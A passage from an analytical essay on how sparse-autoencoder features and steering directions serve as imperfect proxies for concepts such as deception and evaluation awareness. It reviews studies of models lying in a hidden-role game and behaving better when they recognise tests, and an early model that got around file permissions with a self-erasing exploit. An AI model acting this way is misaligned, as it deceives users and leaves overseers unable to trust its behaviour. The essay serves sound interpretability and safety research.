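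Researchers can use measures of general damage to judge how far to raise the steering strength. In AxBench, stronger steering always made the model follow instructions less well, and in earlier layers it eventually reduced the presence of the concept too. *ScopeSAE* (2026) tracks four measures: how much worse the model predicts text (perplexity), how uncertain its predictions become, how far its activations move, and how often its most likely next token stays the same. Doubling the strength multiplied the perplexity measure by 1.6 for one SAE design and by 4.3 for another. Two directions at equal strength can therefore do very different amounts of damage, so comparing them at equal damage is fairer.

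| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy works, and so do random features | General disruption | Lower the strength |
| The proxy works, and random features do not | The direction affects the behaviour | Test related behaviours for side effects |
| The proxy fails, and the supervised direction works | A poor substitute | Raise the strength until damage is equal |
| Both fail without causing damage | Too weak an intervention | Raise the strength or change the layer |
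| Ablation fails, but adding the direction works | Other features carry the same information | Train a new probe on the ablated activations |

The probe in the last row must be trained after the ablation, because an earlier probe may depend on the direction that the ablation removed. If the new probe still detects the concept, the information remains elsewhere in the activation, and the researcher can ablate a group of features or project out a supervised direction. Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. Zaigrajew and colleagues avoid that problem by editing only the final representation, but researchers studying the middle layers of a language model can't do this.

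## How a mismatch changes a study's conclusions

Researchers usually count how often a feature fires, or steer with it, to draw a conclusion about a concept or the model. If the feature is only a proxy for the concept, its errors can hide a real difference or create a false one, and researchers can attribute a real steering effect to the wrong concept.

### Misses and false alarms in a comparison

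Suppose a researcher uses a feature to estimate how common a concept is in a set of texts. The feature has a recall of $r$, and it fires on a share $f$ of the texts without the concept, which is its false-alarm rate. If a share $p$ of the texts contain the concept, the feature fires on a share

$$q = rp + f(1-p)$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$, a true rate of 10 per cent appears as 10.5 per cent. That is nearly right, but only because the missed cases (4 per cent of the texts) and the false alarms (4.5 per cent) almost cancel. A true rate of 20 per cent appears as 16 per cent. The difference between the two sets of texts has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 5.5, since

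$$q_2 - q_1 = (r - f)(p_2 - p_1)$$

The feature still ranks the two sets correctly, although the researcher needs about three times as many texts to detect the difference as with perfect labels. Solving the first equation for $p$ recovers the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. It works only if $r$ and $f$ are correct for the texts being studied, and a proxy's errors often differ between kinds of text.

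| | True rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Apparent rate | "Corrected" with $r = 0.6$, $f = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 10% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10.5% | 10% |
| Second set, same errors | 20% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 16% | 20% |
| Second set, lower recall | 20% | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10% | 9.1% |
| Second set, more false alarms | 10% | 0.6 | 0.15 | 19.5% | 26.4% |

When recall falls to 0.3 in the second set, the concept appears slightly less common there even though it is twice as common. When false alarms rise instead, two sets with the same true rate appear to differ by 9 points, and the correction widens the gap to 16. Changes of this size are realistic. For instance, the "living room" feature missed the French phrase, so using it to compare English and French texts would have made living rooms seem rarely mentioned in French.

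The correction also fails when $r$ is close to $f$, because dividing by the small difference $r - f$ magnifies every error, and at $r = f$ the firings carry no information about the concept. Rare concepts are a problem even for a fairly good feature. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, the feature above fires on about 5.06 per cent of texts, and nearly all of those firings are false alarms. A researcher who estimated $f$ as 0.04 instead of 0.05 would calculate a rate of 1.9 per cent, 19 times too high. An estimate of 0.06 would give a negative rate.

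Researchers can avoid some of this by labelling a sample from each set and estimating $r$ and $f$ separately, but they seldom have labels for concepts such as deception or a model's awareness that someone is testing it. They also draw conclusions that aren't about rates. Suppose they find that suppressing a feature changes the model's answers. To conclude that suppressing deception changes the answers, they need evidence that the feature matches deception. They also need evidence about what the model does when nobody is steering it before they can conclude that its usual answers are deceptive.

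### Lying in a game of hidden roles

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled as deception activate when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model receives an invented transcript of earlier rounds, is told that it leads the Fascists, and must answer players who demand to know its side. The rules forbid lying, but the incoming president can pardon a lie, and the prompt tells the model to care only about winning. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

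For Gemma 2, the researchers looked up features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Four of them, including "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The researchers then used a Goodfire SAE to steer Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game with snails and slugs. They turned more than 100 deception-related features down to the minimum, but none stopped the model from lying about its faction.

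The silent features show the risk of relying on such labels to detect lies. Their recall on these lies was low, so a monitor built on them would mostly have classified the model as honest. One likely reason for the low recall is that an honest Liberal would also write "I am a Liberal". A feature that responds to stories or news reports about deception has little to respond to in that sentence, whatever the model's reasons for writing it.

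The result would have been clearer with a matched control in which the same transcript assigns the model to the Liberals, making the same answer true. Any feature that fires equally in both versions responds to the game rather than to the false answer. This may well apply to "secrecy in interactions", since every role in the game is secret. Examples of texts on which the four silent features do fire would also have helped show what those features detect. The paper's main text reports neither control.

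The steering result has a partial control. Steering with a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them, so the steering tool worked. But bananas are tied to particular words, and keeping a word out of the output is easier than changing a strategy. A feature for another behaviour, such as flattery, would have been a closer comparison.

The number of trials matters too. In the tests of lying without steering, it ranged from 2 to 30 per model, and the researchers lost some records when a hosting service closed. The main text doesn't report the number of trials per steered feature. If each feature had five trials, one that made the model honest 45 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of producing five lies ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). But if several of the more than 100 features had effects that large, some honest answers would almost certainly have appeared, so strong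 effects must be rare among the features they tried.

Other work suggests that the failure concerns these features rather than deception in general. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steers with directions computed from examples of deception and compares them with six random directions. A language model scored how deceptive the answers were:

| Direction subtracted at strength 1 | Leaving out information | Making things up |
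|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 6.2 |
| From instructed deception, at the end of the prompt | 17.4 | 1.3 |
| From spontaneous deception, at the end of the prompt | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Six random directions | 44.7–59.9 | 4.1–10.5 |

Both directions reduced deception below the random range while the answers stayed coherent. However, subtracting a direction taken from the model's responses during spontaneous deception raised the score for making things up to 20.4, so even a direction built from real examples can have the opposite effect from the one its name suggests.

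Random controls alone would not show what the labelled features represent. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) reports an empirical p-value for each of ten features it steers. Its feature labels include "secret", "reveal" and "confidentiality and secrecy". A significant result for "reveal" would be good evidence that the feature affects lying, but the feature might still represent disclosure or just the word "reveal".

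Deception-related features do sometimes fire during concealment. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, describes an early version that found a way around its file permissions and designed the exploit to erase itself. Features for strategic manipulation and concealment fired as it wrote the code. In another episode, no concerning features were active during a search that accidentally returned a forbidden answer, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This contrast within one transcript is better evidence than firing alone. But the model had also called its method "sneaky", so some features may have responded to the wording. Two selected transcripts also cannot give a recall rate.

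DeLeeuw and colleagues also report a success with a similar problem. They gave Llama 70B a chance to trade on inside information in 149 prompts, then compared SAE activations from when it made the trade with those from when it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters. The features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "financial trading transactions", which describe the contents of a trade. The clusters may therefore reflect what the texts are about rather than whether the model was breaking a rule.

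The subtitle of *The Secret Agenda* includes the claim that "our current safety tools are blind". The evidence about features supports a narrower claim, that searching the labels for deception did not turn up a feature that could detect or control it in this game. The dictionaries may still contain a match for the concept, because the researchers did not rank all features on lies against matched honest answers. The transcripts are enough to show that the models lied, without any evidence from features. But the models had been instructed to win a bluffing game, so their lies are weak evidence about how often they would deceive someone without such an instruction. DeLeeuw and colleagues call the results preliminary.

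### Deception features and claims of experience

DeLeeuw and colleagues came to doubt the feature labels because a feature did not activate. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that steering similar features had a strong effect, and they relied on the labels to interpret it.

They first asked seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, in a prompt that didn't mention consciousness, and then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. Most models almost never did so after prompts about Roman history or the concept of consciousness, or with no preparation, but Claude Opus 4 claimed experience in every trial without preparation.

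To test whether such claims are role-play, Berg and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B with features from a Goodfire SAE. The six features they show have labels such as "acts of deception and dishonesty" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". In each of 50 trials per condition, they suppressed or amplified two to four features together and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" If the claims were role-play, amplifying these features should have made them more common. It did the reverse:

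| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of experience after the self-referential prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims of experience after the three other prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Toxicity, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, from 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| Violence, from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to test whether the features affect honesty in general. Companies train chat models to deny being conscious, so the researchers added the last three measures, along with sexual content and self-harm, to check whether suppression simply weakened that training. If it had, it should also have produced more of the other content that training discourages, but it did not. However, the scores were already close to the minimum, so a small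 weakening might not have been visible.

The difference between 96 and 16 per cent is far too large to be sampling error. General disruption also would not easily explain why suppressing the features and amplifying them have opposite effects. So the claim about the features is fairly secure, at least for this model and this prompt.

The claim that the features represent the model's own dishonesty is much less secure. Berg and colleagues do not report steering with unrelated features, so it is unclear how unusual these effects are. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that steering with many different concepts makes models somewhat more likely to affirm unusual claims about their internal states. When the models were asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, the share of yes answers peaked at 12 to 16 per cent. A bias of that size could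 not produce 96 per cent by itself, but it could add to the effect of a prompt that already encourages such claims.

The TruthfulQA result is the best evidence for a link with honesty, because the questions are unrelated to consciousness. But it compares suppression with amplification, so the difference may arise because amplification damaged the model's answers while suppression barely changed them. Amplifying unrelated features might also damage the answers.

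One of Berg and colleagues' features is labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered with a feature of the same name in the same model, apparently the same one, and Llama continued to lie about its faction at both the lowest and the highest setting. If suppressing the feature made the model honest, it should have had some effect there. The two studies used different prompts, and Berg and colleagues combined several features, so the results don't contradict each other, but DeLeeuw and colleagues' result makes the honesty interpretation harder to sustain for that feature.

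The steered answers suggest another possibility, that these features promote the topic of pretence. With the features amplified, one answer described the model as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and another called its words "a fabrication of awareness". If so, amplification would lead a model asked whether it is conscious to write about illusion and fabrication, and to deny consciousness, without making it less honest. Suppressing the features would remove this vocabulary from the denials and might make the model more likely to answer yes.

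Deception features can be broad. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a "fraud/deception" feature that fires on descriptions of scams. It also fired when a user asked the model to play a human character in a harmless exercise, and on an instruction to write "empathetic, professional emails", before anything deceptive appeared in the prompt. Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the role-play as deceptive. If the Llama features are similar, suppressing them might change which character the model adopts, and a human-like character would say that it is conscious.

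*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) criticizes the argument on different grounds. It holds that the model reproduces human descriptions of experience from its training text without representing them as role-play, a possibility Berg and colleagues acknowledge. Deception features would then not be expected to activate on the claims, and their inactivity would not show that the claims are sincere. This is a good objection to treating the claims as honest reports, but it does not explain why amplifying the features brings back the denials.

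No study has clearly replicated the steering result. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) includes one of Berg and colleagues' self-referential prompts among its tests and reaches the negative conclusion in its title. That conclusion bears more on the prompting experiment than on the steering experiment. It also comes from small models, and Berg and colleagues had found stronger effects in larger ones.

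A better test of the concept would include questions about other attributes. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), researchers tried to steer two models with a difference of means between claims and denials of consciousness. Checks showed that the direction also made the models claim other attributes. Nearly all the example pairs concerned mental attributes, so a check that asked only about those would have missed the problem. The researchers decided not to use the steering runs as evidence. Berg and colleagues could ask their steered model whether it has hands or can see the user. If suppression also produced false claims of that kind, the effect would be hard to describe as greater honesty.

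Berg and colleagues suggest that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience", though they do not claim that current models are conscious. This claim about the models depends on the features being a good match for deception and role-play, and on those features driving the denials in ordinary use. The evidence establishes neither, so the experiment gives little reason to believe the models' affirmations of experience over their denials.

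### Evaluation awareness in Claude models

Models that recognize a safety test may behave better in it than they would in real use. Companies therefore want to know how a model would behave if it did not recognize the test, and suppressing the relevant features is one way to find out.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the first experiment in the series. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and looked for features that were more active in the final version than in an early one on tests that tempt a model to misbehave. They selected four, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". They found six more through informal searches, partly by checking which features fired when the model mentioned being tested. These included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons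 or tests from fate or God".

None of the ten labels refers to an AI recognizing a safety evaluation, so all ten features are proxies. The researchers also built four contrastive vectors, each the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

Researchers suppressed each direction on 100 "honeypot" prompts, which give the model a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. Without steering, the model mentioned in more than 80 per cent of cases that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions made such mentions less common. Suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9 per cent of cases, though the rate for most directions was between 0 and 5 per cent. Ten random SAE features, applied at the same strength as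 the selected ones, reduced the mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions.

The other two studies lack this useful control. If each random feature was tested on all 100 prompts, there were about 1,000 runs without a misaligned action, so sampling error cannot explain a rate of 8 per cent. But ten features are a small sample of a large dictionary. If 26 per cent of all features could cause misaligned actions, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The random features also matched only the selected SAE features in size, not the contrastive vectors, whose sizes varied.

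The effect of suppression depended on the test. It led to misaligned actions in one or a few cases across 50 prompts about sabotaging research, and in none of the tests involving financial crime. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features, and one of the strongest came from the "fake or suspicious content" feature.

That feature, which promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", shows how a mismatch could change the conclusion. Suppressing it might make the model less aware that a scenario is artificial, or less alert to wrongdoing within the scenario. Either effect could make the model more willing to go along with a harmful request, the most common failure Anthropic saw. But a less alert model's behavior is weak evidence of how the ordinary model behaves when it believes a situation is real.

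Anthropic raises a similar objection, that the directions might combine evaluation awareness with alignment. It considers this unlikely because the contrastive prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not seem to encode ethics. The agreement between the features and the contrastive vectors, which came from different procedures, supports this view. The argument is weaker for "fake or suspicious content", because fraud is a kind of wrongdoing. Anthropic also notes that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

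Later cards repeat the experiment with different directions:

| Model | Directions suppressed | Misaligned behaviour in automated audits | Random controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 SAE features, 4 contrastive vectors | Increased with several directions | SAE features: clearly weaker than the strongest effects |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SAE features, 4 contrastive vectors | Increased modestly | SAE features: similar effects, but weaker |
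| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 contrastive vectors | Increased moderately with one vector | Neutral contrastive vectors: much weaker |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 contrastive vectors | Increased moderately with all three | Neutral contrastive vectors: modest or not significant |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic ranked features by how well they separated sets of transcripts, such as those in which a model knew it was being evaluated and those in which it did not, then read through the list and picked notable ones. Steering with random features, as well as with the chosen ones, made the model behave worse in the audits. Anthropic concludes that some of the effect, though probably not all, comes from steering itself. On tests of deceiving users and of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), random directions sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did, and some of the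 chosen ones improved behaviour.

Anthropic infers that evaluation awareness matters less to Opus 4.5 than to Sonnet 4.5, but warns that the two experiments are not directly comparable. A problem similar to unequal recall could also explain the difference. If the Opus 4.5 directions matched evaluation awareness less well, suppressing them would have less effect even if awareness mattered just as much. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua suggests steering at several layers until the model stops mentioning tests altogether, which would give more confidence that the awareness is gone. A commenter there objects that this could also suppress other traits, such as a willingness to say controversial things. The model might then stop mentioning the test but still be influenced by it.

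The cards for the next two models in the table use no SAE features for suppression. Anthropic tested four contrastive vectors on Opus 4.6, and only one, which contrasts a test with an ordinary conversation, had more than a small effect. The random vectors came from pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", so they controlled for how the vectors were built as well as for steering. All four main vectors were meant to capture evaluation awareness or something close to it, so their different effects suggest that at least some are poor matches. Anthropic also offers another interpretation, that checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also check in real use, and the suppressed model would behave worse than the one users meet.

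For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used vectors for recognizing tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing any of them moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The last vector has an obvious weakness as a proxy for awareness, because its examples also depict misaligned conduct.

The same card estimates how often the model suspects a test without mentioning it. The researchers used an activation verbalizer, which describes activations in words, and had a language model grade the descriptions. In the automated audits, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed suspicion of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In real use inside the company, seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3 per cent) showed it.

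If all seven were false alarms, 0.3 per cent is an estimate of $f$, and the correction gives a rough range for the true rate in the audits:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed recall | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.0 | 7.3% |
| 0.3% | 0.5 | 14.7% |
| 5% | 1.0 | 2.7% |

The verbalizer's recall is unknown, and Anthropic warns that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes situations like those in the audits. A linear probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two is a poor detector. The 7.6 per cent figure is therefore better evidence that unspoken evaluation awareness occurs than of how often it occurs.

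The question remains open in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions evaluation much more often than earlier models, but the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. In Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found significant awareness of evaluation, which the model does not always put into words.

In these system cards, the evidence for a claim about the directions is good for Sonnet 4.5 and mixed for Opus 4.5. The claim about the concept has some support, because directions from several sources reduced mentions of testing, but it is unclear which of them represent awareness itself. Anthropic makes a suitably limited claim about Sonnet 4.5, that its good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. Even in the honeypot tests with the largest effect, the steered model misbehaved less often than Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering, at about 11 per cent.

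In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic also draws an inference from missing features. It found no deception or secrecy features among those that changed during training, and reports this alongside its conclusion that it saw no evidence of sophisticated strategic deception. It adds that the experiments were "far from airtight" and that absence of evidence does not settle the question. The inactive features in *The Secret Agenda* show why that caution is necessary.
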